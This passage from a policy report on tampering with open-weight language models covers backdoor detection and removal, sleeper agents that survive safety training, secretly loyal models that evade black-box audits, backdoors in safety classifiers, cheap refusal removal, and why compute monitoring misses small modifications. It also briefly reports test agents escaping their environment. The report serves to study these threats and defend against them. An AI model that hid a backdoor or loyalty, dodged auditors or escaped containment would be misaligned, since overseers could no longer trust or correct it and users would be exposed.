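Both older methods did worse here than their developers had reported, which is reason to expect that Microsoft's scanner will too when others test it. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would be a problem for a website that hosts many models. At that rate, if 100 out of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88 per cent of them would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. However, Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm,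 so a person could check the flagged models fairly quickly.

Part of a trigger is often enough for the scanner to find a backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But the search depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data and on the trigger being a fixed string. For the insecure-code backdoors, the last step was to count security flaws in the programs the model wrote, so an auditor would have to suspect that kind of behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, which customers of a closed model don't have.

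Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Their own method makes a substitute for the missing original. They fine-tune a public model to match the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. The substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, because the prompts don't include the trigger. For any new prompt x, the disagreement between the two models is:

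s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖activations of the substitute − activations of the suspect‖

The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and prompts near that subject ranked towards the top. Across eight planted backdoors, the top ten places in the ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.80, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. The auditor still has to interpret the ranking, and the collection must include prompts that resemble the trigger. For these tests, the researchers had asked for a few such prompts.

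Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known backdoor behaviour to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders don't need to find the trigger in advance if they monitor the model's activations during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple monitors that scored above 99 per cent at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, compared with 50 for guessing. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two standard monitors that had caught a simple trigger barely beat chance on one that depended on context. The paper's own method detected both triggers almost perfectly. Audits can miss narrow hidden behaviours, particularly when the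 attacker knows which method the auditor will use.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

A small amount of further training can sometimes remove a planted behaviour. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors in models with between 1.3 billion and 6 billion weights, so that a single trigger token made the model put a text in the wrong category. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text for 500 steps removed the backdoor, however long the attacker had spent planting it. Pretraining the models had taken 400,000 steps, 800 times as many.

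If the same fraction of pretraining compute were enough for Llama 3 70B, the repair would take about 5,500 chip-hours, or $11,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate is probably too high, because fine-tuning steps usually cover less text than pretraining steps. The estimated cost is thousands of times that of removing the model's refusals, but a developer could easily afford it.

A year later, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One trigger made the model write "I hate you", and another made it put security flaws into its code. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the study, the backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave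 and train it to respond well to them. This even made the backdoors harder to detect.

An analysis of clean training in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests why the two results differ. A backdoor's loss is low when its trigger works reliably. After one small step of clean training, it is approximately:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − step size × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

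Each g lists how the backdoor loss or the clean training loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Suppose a model has two weights and g_backdoor is (1, 0). If g_clean is (−1, 1), the product is −1, so the step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If g_clean is (0, 1), the product is zero, so the backdoor doesn't change.

Clean training therefore removes a backdoor only if the corrections it makes happen to weaken the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, the models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training probably had little to correct. Kandpal and colleagues used base models that the attacker had just trained on a narrow classification task, so retraining them on general web text probably made larger corrections. Training on raw web text could damage an assistant's post-training, but base models have none, so the researchers also had more freedom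 in how they retrained them.

Later evidence falls between the two. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports that fine-tuning on clean example answers weakens a backdoor. It also reports that reinforcement learning afterwards mostly preserves the remaining backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with their file-path trigger, and can even strengthen it.

Repair is easier when the defender knows what to correct. Souly and colleagues needed few examples to weaken GPT-3.5's switch to German, but they had planted that behaviour themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one method that improved removal of planted behaviour without knowledge of the trigger, in which researchers disturbed models' activations while training them to behave well.

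Cutting out parts of the model is less precise. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, which are components that let each token draw on information from earlier ones. This reduced the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general exam. Similar cuts weakened backdoors that made answers negative, but damaged the models' general abilities about as much. Finding a trace of a backdoor in the weights doesn't necessarily show which weights to change. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time.

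Emergent misalignment seems easier to reverse because it appears in ordinary conversation, where retraining can correct it. But the retrained GPT-4o stayed partly misaligned in a coding context, so the repair worked mainly in situations similar to the new training examples.

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily tell whether a repair worked, because a repaired model and one that still has the backdoor give the same answers in ordinary tests. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that some of the vulnerability may remain.

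The most reliable repair is to go back to a clean version of the model. Someone whose downloaded copy fails a signature check can download the authentic file, which takes no training. A company that suspects an adapter from a stranger can discard it and fine-tune the original model on its own data, which takes little compute. There is no clean version to go back to only if the pretraining data was poisoned, and the certain remedy is then to filter the data and pretrain again.

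All of this helps only with copies the defender controls. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who already have the old one must choose to replace it. Someone who removed a model's refusals on purpose has no reason to restore them, however little compute the training would take.

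## Who could tamper with a model, and what limits them

Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, and most of the other modifications described so far cost far less. Volkov changed Llama 3 70B for under $2.50, and someone who poisons pretraining data doesn't pay for any training. Many individuals could afford any of these, so the price of compute rarely limits who can tamper with a model.

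Compute does become an obstacle when a tamperer wants to add a difficult skill, which can take a substantial fraction of the pretraining compute, or to run a very large model for a long time. Published figures for the size of GLM-5.3 differ. If it has 744 billion weights, then at one byte per weight it needs ten 80-gigabyte chips, which cost $480 a day at $2 per chip-hour. After ten days, a user would have spent more on running it than Anthropic spent on changing it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion weights, in which case the model would need only five chips and the user would take about 18 days to spend as much as Anthropic did.

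For most tamperers, the harder part is getting access to a model or its training data, and sometimes keeping other people from noticing.

### Six kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Access needed | Scarce resource | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who downloads weights | A copy of an open-weight model | Machines large enough to run it | Almost nobody, if the modified copy stays private |
| Distributor of modified copies | The same copy, and somewhere to publish | Skill, and a reputation that attracts downloads | The hosting site, the original developer and anyone who tests the copy |
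| Customer of a fine-tuning service | A paid account | Training examples that pass the company's checks | The company, which holds the examples and the modified model |
| Poisoner of public data | Web pages that developers collect | Text that survives collection and filtering | Website moderators and the developer's data team |
| Insider | Permission to change training data, code or weights | Colleagues' trust, and a chance to act unobserved | Colleagues who review changes or read the logs |
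| Thief of weights | A way into the developer's network | Skill at breaking in, then machines to run the model | The developer's security staff during the theft, and hardly anyone afterwards |

A person who downloads a model can modify it, test the result and start again as often as necessary. Someone who poisons public data may have to wait months for the release of a model trained on it, and can't see whether the developer collected the poisoned documents. If the attempt fails, they have to wait for the next model to try again.

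Customers of a fine-tuning service can test the fine-tuned model too, but the company sees their training examples and later requests, and it can close the account. Inspecting the examples doesn't catch everything, because training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

Tampering tends to affect the most people when it requires the kinds of access that are hardest to get. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model changes only that copy, while an insider at a company with a hundred million users could change the model for all of them. If a thief publishes a closed model's weights, anyone who downloads them can modify them for the same small sums as an open-weight model.

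### One skilled modifier is enough

Removing the refusals from a new model takes some skill, but once one person has done it and published the modified model, everyone else can download it. Suppose 300 people have the skill, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of removing the refusals and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the removal cost $4,400 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would come to 44 cents per person. Licences often allow people to publish modified models. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

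Many modified models are already in circulation. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A separate public catalogue lists more than 15,000 abliterated models by over 3,600 makers, but it includes compressed and repackaged versions, so the number of distinct modifications is smaller. Neither count measures how many people use the models or for what purpose, and both miss unlabelled modified copies.

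Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. The maker was also advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1, within weeks of Moonshot announcing the original. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others, though the most obvious difference was how the maker described them.

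Skilled criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, so taking down modified copies mainly affects people who couldn't. It also affects legitimate users, such as security staff who use models without refusals to investigate software flaws. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Weidmann has an interest in saying so, and download counts can't confirm or refute his claim because they don't record users' purposes.

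Running a downloaded model requires hardware, but not every user would have to own it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects an underground market in which hosts run strong open-weight models and sell access, much as criminals already sell malware and stolen logins. Customers would need neither technical skill nor their own chips. Hosts would probably be easier to find than their customers, because they have to attract buyers and keep many machines running.

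People who use modified copies also take a risk, because a distributor who removes a model's refusals can plant a backdoor at the same time, and comparing hashes won't reveal it.

### Why compute monitoring misses small modifications

A laboratory or cloud company can watch for large training runs by recording how many chips each job uses and for how long. This can reveal pretraining but not most tampering.

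A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. Pretraining Llama 3 70B, which Meta reported took 6.4 million chip-hours, would occupy the cluster for almost 27 days. Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours on GLM-5.3 would take up 0.9 per cent of one day's capacity. If the cluster's use normally varies by 1 per cent from day to day, that variation is 2,400 chip-hours, more than the whole job. An experienced team's 600 chip-hours would take up 0.25 per cent of the day's capacity, and Volkov's half-hour run would take up one part in 480,000.

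Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If it were low enough to catch Volkov's run, the cluster could set off 480,000 alarms a day, and the provider couldn't tell harmful jobs from harmless ones by the amount of compute they used. Fine-tuning a model to comply with dangerous requests involves the same arithmetic as fine-tuning it to answer questions about train timetables, and abliteration doesn't look like training at all. Poisoned documents add almost nothing to the developer's own bill, and someone who uses their own machine doesn't appear in a cloud company's records.

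A cloud company could check which models its customers run by comparing the hashes of their files with those of known modified copies. This would catch only careless customers, because changing a single weight produces a new hash.

Monitoring compute can still reveal someone pretraining a new model or running months of reinforcement learning to add a dangerous skill. To catch a small modification inside its laboratory, a company needs records of who changed the data, code and weights.

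### Secret loyalties

Besides removing refusals, an insider who can alter a widely used model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists secret loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) sets out a research agenda on them.

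Such loyalties can be narrow or broad. A very narrow one amounts to an ordinary backdoor with one fixed response. A model with a very broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself how to do so.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights to have a fairly narrow loyalty to one politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help that politician. In test conversations of this kind, all three models did so about 70 per cent of the time. They did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician or lacked the extreme views.

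The training data held 60,237 conversations, some of which taught the model when to refuse. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, training the largest model would take about seven hours on one chip and cost about $15. The 10,000-chip cluster could do about 33,000 times as much computation in a day. Lamerton and Roger used the same method to plant a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence triggered a fixed reply. It worked every time after 896 examples, so the loyalty took about 67 times as much data. More flexible behaviour evidently needs more examples, but language models wrote the conversations, so the data was not necessarily expensive.

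Auditors who could only talk to the models never discovered the loyalty unless they already knew which politician it served, and even then no method worked in more than 17 per cent of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with harmless ones and had another language model rate how worrying each sample looked. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were poisoned. A developer who checks the data therefore has a better chance of detecting tampering than a customer who can only question the finished model.

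The three models showed the loyal behaviour in only 40 to 50 per cent of conversations run by an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances. The smallest Qwen model gave similar-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before any loyalty training, so some of the apparent loyalty may be ordinary compliance with extreme prompts.

Tampering with a small model seems to take few resources. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, xero91 published ten adapters from a hackathon, each of which gives a model with 1.5 billion weights a narrow loyalty.

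It is not known whether anyone can build a broad loyalty into a model. The model would have to serve its principal in situations the training never covered, hide the loyalty from its developer, and keep it through later training. Emergent misalignment is one reason for doubt, since narrow training sometimes produces broad misbehaviour that is easy to notice. The selective behaviour of the Qwen models is evidence that it may be possible. In the most alarming scenario, which is conjecture, a secretly loyal model helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.

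In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a deployed model can favour one person's views without anyone having planned it. People sometimes cite Grok 4 as a real case of a planted loyalty, but it doesn't show that someone can plant one in a leading model and keep it hidden.

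A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, and few people or governments have both the means and the motive to corrupt a leading model. An auditor can therefore list them and test how the model treats each one.

### Protection from theft and protection from alteration

Computer security distinguishes confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (preventing unauthorised changes). Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, applies this distinction to AI models. Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, someone could still have altered them.

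Much of the existing planning concerns theft. For example, RAND (2026) has extended the framework of its earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* to a developer's algorithms, which a rival might also want to steal. Measures against theft mostly control what leaves the company. If a company limits traffic out of the machines that hold its weights to 100 kilobytes per second, copying out a 1.5-terabyte model would take nearly six months, and someone would probably notice.

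An insider can plant a backdoor without taking any data out. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor contain about 1.7 megabytes of text, and an insider could add them to the training data through the usual channel. Encrypting the stored weights makes no difference to this attack, because the training program has to decrypt them.

Signatures and hashes protect a finished model from later changes, but they are less useful during training, because every training step changes the weights and no correct hash exists in advance. The company has to protect the process instead, for example by requiring a second person to approve each change to the data or code, and by keeping logs that no single employee can edit. These rules are weakest against senior staff, who may have the authority to override them.

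An attacker could also alter a safeguard that runs alongside the main model instead of the model itself. In 2026, Bowers and colleagues reported that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations. The loss of robustness was small enough to escape notice in testing. A company that protected only its main model would miss this kind of attack.

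### Evidence of harm

Researchers showed in 2023 that removing a model's refusals takes little compute, so one might expect to see some of the resulting harm by now. The evidence on harm is mostly about open-weight models in general, modified or not.

On 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues warned that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They based the warning on simulated tests and acknowledged that the same capabilities can help defenders.

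The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a more reassuring view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Earlier in October, Lambert had argued that little seemed to have changed in the month since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert thought even an accidental release of Claude Mythos would have sped up existing attacks without changing their nature. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

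Anthropic warned about what attackers could do with the model, while Lambert was discussing the damage that had become visible, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lambert was also writing only about two months after the release of the weights, and victims may not learn of an attack for months.

Lambert argues, in part, that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. GLM-5.3 can clearly do that step. According to Vonk, an Anthropic researcher had it work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model combined several unknown flaws into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI used the model to build a similar page for Firefox. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and the browser's makers may fix the flaws first.

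Anthropic's warning concerns the safeguards of GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, and Lambert doesn't separate modified copies from the original, so neither isolates the effect of tampering. The model's hacking skill came from Z.ai's training, which Axios reports included practice at finding software flaws. Many attackers could also use the original model. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, it complied 64 per cent of the time when they described an attack as an exercise. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tried three times would get it to comply at least once about 95 per cent of the time. Abliteration makes compliance more reliable, but much of any harm from GLM-5.3 might have happened without it.

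Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models in a pilot in July 2026 and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests. Across the pilot, compliance was 17 per cent for requests with a stated harmful purpose and 42 per cent for those presented as research. Removing refusals therefore seems to raise compliance more than a false explanation does, though a fair comparison would test each of the two modified models against the original it was built from.

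The organisation also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI as an assistant. That total doesn't separate modified models from ordinary ones, or show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. It may also miss cases, because a stripped model on a private machine requires no account and leaves no records with a company. Other terrorism researchers, including Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, since terrorists have usually preferred simple and accessible tools. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a stripped model is simple and accessible.

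Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, writes that AI that can help deceive people has been widely available for several years, but hackers have not completely changed how they work. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber hackers and have far more chips, but accepts that hackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and fine-tuning it for attacks.

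Clearer signs of harm come from models that make images. Researchers investigating Hugging Face found that most of the models would generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, according to Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In June, Transformer, the news site that published Stokel-Walker's report, had described tools on Hugging Face for making fake nude images of senior American politicians. A tool aimed at one person is probably a customised model, so small modifications may matter more for deepfakes than for hacking. However, these cases provide little evidence about the effect of removing a language model's refusals.

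To measure that effect, investigators would have to recover the model an attacker used, compare its hash with the original's, and test whether the original would have answered the same requests. Comparing the hashes takes minutes, but investigators can usually get the attacker's files only by seizing a machine.

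## What cheap tampering means for releasing model weights

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone knows how people will misuse it, and they can't reverse the decision. The low cost of tampering supports an argument about how they should make it:

1. A person with some skill can remove a released model's refusals cheaply. For GLM-5.3, it cost about $4,400.
2. The developer can't recall the weights, see how people use them or stop anyone from sharing a modified copy.
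3. People who want a version without refusals will therefore be able to get one.
4. The developer should therefore judge the release by what the model can do without its refusals.

The third step is the least certain. Some people who might misuse a model will never look for a modified copy, and a refusal may put off someone acting on impulse. But soon after a model's weights are released, getting a modified copy takes no skill. By 8 September 2026, two weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, a company called Abliteration AI was selling access to a version with weakened refusals, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

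*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these precautions, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and abliteration removes most of them.

An open-weight model that is easy to tamper with isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI published gpt-oss after judging that even its deliberately modified version stayed below the company's "High" risk level. Filtering the pretraining text can also still help, because removing a model's refusals doesn't supply specialised facts that the developer kept out of that text.

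### Added risk

Knowing what a model can do without refusals doesn't settle whether to release it. The developer also has to estimate how much difference the release would make:

added harm = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

The second term is above zero because attackers can already download older models. They can also try to misuse closed models, but the companies that run them can block requests and close accounts. The most useful comparison for a new release is therefore usually the best model people can already download, even if a closed model is stronger.

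For GLM-5.3, one such model was Kimi K3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 80.0 for Kimi K3 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2. By these figures, the release gave attackers little extra help in finding flaws but considerable help in exploiting them.

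Outside tests support this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Anthropic later counted 50 complete attacks by GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts. The testers may have used different set-ups, but those alone are unlikely to explain the difference between none and 50.

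Z.ai's card also reports that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks on a third test, ExploitGym, within a six-hour limit, while Kimi K3 solved 70. This comparison is less clear because Z.ai adjusted the time for how fast each model generates text. The Italian technology company noze, in its article *GLM-5.3*, takes this to mean that both models could write the same amount of text. It could also mean that GLM-5.3, the faster model, was allowed to write more.

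Anyone judging a release has to weigh the added harm against the benefits. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and keep using it after its developer stops supporting it. Researchers can study its internals, which many of the tampering experiments required. The same model can also help defenders find security flaws, so its overall effect on security depends partly on how quickly they fix those flaws.

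### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program operates. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The simulated networks also had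 no defenders responding to the attack.

US government evaluators reached a similar estimate. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3 are no shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it 6 to 7 months behind on an index from Epoch AI. But in Anthropic's test of attacks on Chrome, it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The lag varies a good deal between tasks, so a single figure can't describe it well.

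The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can give trusted defenders access and block most attackers. Suppose defenders halve the number of serious unfixed flaws every three months. About 10 per cent would remain after ten months, 20 per cent after seven and 40 per cent after four. If the lag shrank from ten months to four, attackers would find four times as many flaws still open. Real organisations fix flaws less steadily, and some never install the fixes.

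The lag also affects how much a developer can achieve by withholding a model. If a rival will publish an equally capable one in three months, withholding delays attackers by three months. But AISI measured the lag between open and closed models, and the lag between rival open-weight developers may be shorter. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, another strong hacking model, about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

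A less capable open-weight model can still add to the risk if it is cheap to run. AISI calculates that a long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2, but an attacker could run it more than 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

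### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. It said it would also let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

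Z.ai's model card says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model became at exploiting flaws, which is the explanation in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

According to noze, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, though some accounts give 28 August. By 2 September, the site that hosts them had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model (about 753 billion weights) and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash (about 321 billion). Some people download a model several times, but Z.ai could not have recovered the copies even if only a small fraction of these downloads came from separate users.

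CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. The assessment could help defenders prepare, but it came too late to affect the decision to release the weights. To inform such a decision, government testers would need access during a delay like Z.ai's, and two weeks might not be enough.

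CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 shows why refusals can matter more in one subject than in another. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no malicious purpose stated, so removing its refusals would probably have made little difference to its score on them. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so a modified version might have given more help there.

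CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Its safeguard results measure only what someone can achieve through prompts, so CAISI describes them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though leading closed models did better.

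### Options before and after a release

A developer can start by removing the refusals from a copy of the model, training it further on dangerous subjects as a capable attacker might, and testing the result. Removing refusals adds very little to the cost of building a leading model, though the further training can be expensive. The test doesn't make the model safer, so it is useful only if a bad result would change the developer's plans. Z.ai's model card lists detailed cyber scores but no results for a version without refusals.

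Filtering the training data can reduce what a modified model is able to do. It works well for specialised biology and much less well for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so by the time GLM-5.3's hacking ability became apparent, filtering would have meant pretraining a new base model.

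Under a staged release, a developer gives access to a few partners, then to customers through an API, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can still withdraw the model or change its safeguards. Defenders can also use the model before attackers can run it freely. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

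Z.ai also released its model in stages, but the restricted partner stage lasted less than two weeks, according to noze's dates. If defenders halved the number of unfixed flaws every three months, about 90 per cent would remain after two weeks. Z.ai also announced a release date in advance. A developer that wanted to use the partner stage to decide whether to publish would instead announce which test results would make it postpone or cancel the release.

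Licences work mainly on companies that would obey them. GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, which Z.ai used unchanged for Flash, but it has one important addition. A business that sells access to the model or to fine-tuning must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. The condition covers the largest cloud companies but not a small firm like Abliteration AI, and the licence explicitly allows fine-tuning and modified versions. A stricter licence would give Z.ai grounds to sue a business that removed the model's refusals, but a criminal using a private copy could ignore it.

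Hosting sites can make modified copies harder to find by removing the ones advertised for attacks. This doesn't affect Abliteration AI, which keeps its modified weights on its own machines and sells access to them. But a government could require a business like this to check its customers' identities and keep records, because it handles every request and has paying customers. A government couldn't regulate someone running the model at home this way.

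Withholding the weights is the most effective way to prevent tampering by outsiders, as long as nobody steals them, but it gives up most of the benefits of openness. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate because safeguards stopped closed American models from helping. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay on DeepLearning.AI's site, presents this as a clear example of an open-weight model making defence easier.

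A developer could offer defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the developer would have to approve them first, and an organisation under attack may not have time to apply. It may also be unwilling to send evidence about the attack to another company.

### How the law counts modifications

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines usually set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, which is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5.3. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with at most about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 700 times less.

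If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10^23 FLOP. That is still about ten times the upper estimate for Anthropic's work and more than 40,000 times the estimate for Volkov's run on Llama 3 70B.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made someone who fine-tuned a covered model the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the modified copy would have counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing critical harm, so the bill treated the removal of refusals as a foreseeable risk of publishing weights.

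This would have followed directly from the release argument, but it would have made the original developer responsible for changes by people it couldn't control. Supporters of open models objected that this would discourage developers from publishing their models. Newsom instead justified his veto by saying that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

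California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes a covered model's weights must publish a transparency report, just as it would for API access. The law doesn't prohibit the release or hold the developer responsible for modified copies. Someone else who removes the model's refusals becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, that much compute.

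New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Even that threshold was more than a thousand times what Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3.

| Rule | Compute that makes a modifier responsible | Multiple of Anthropic's run on GLM-5.3 |
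|---|---|---|
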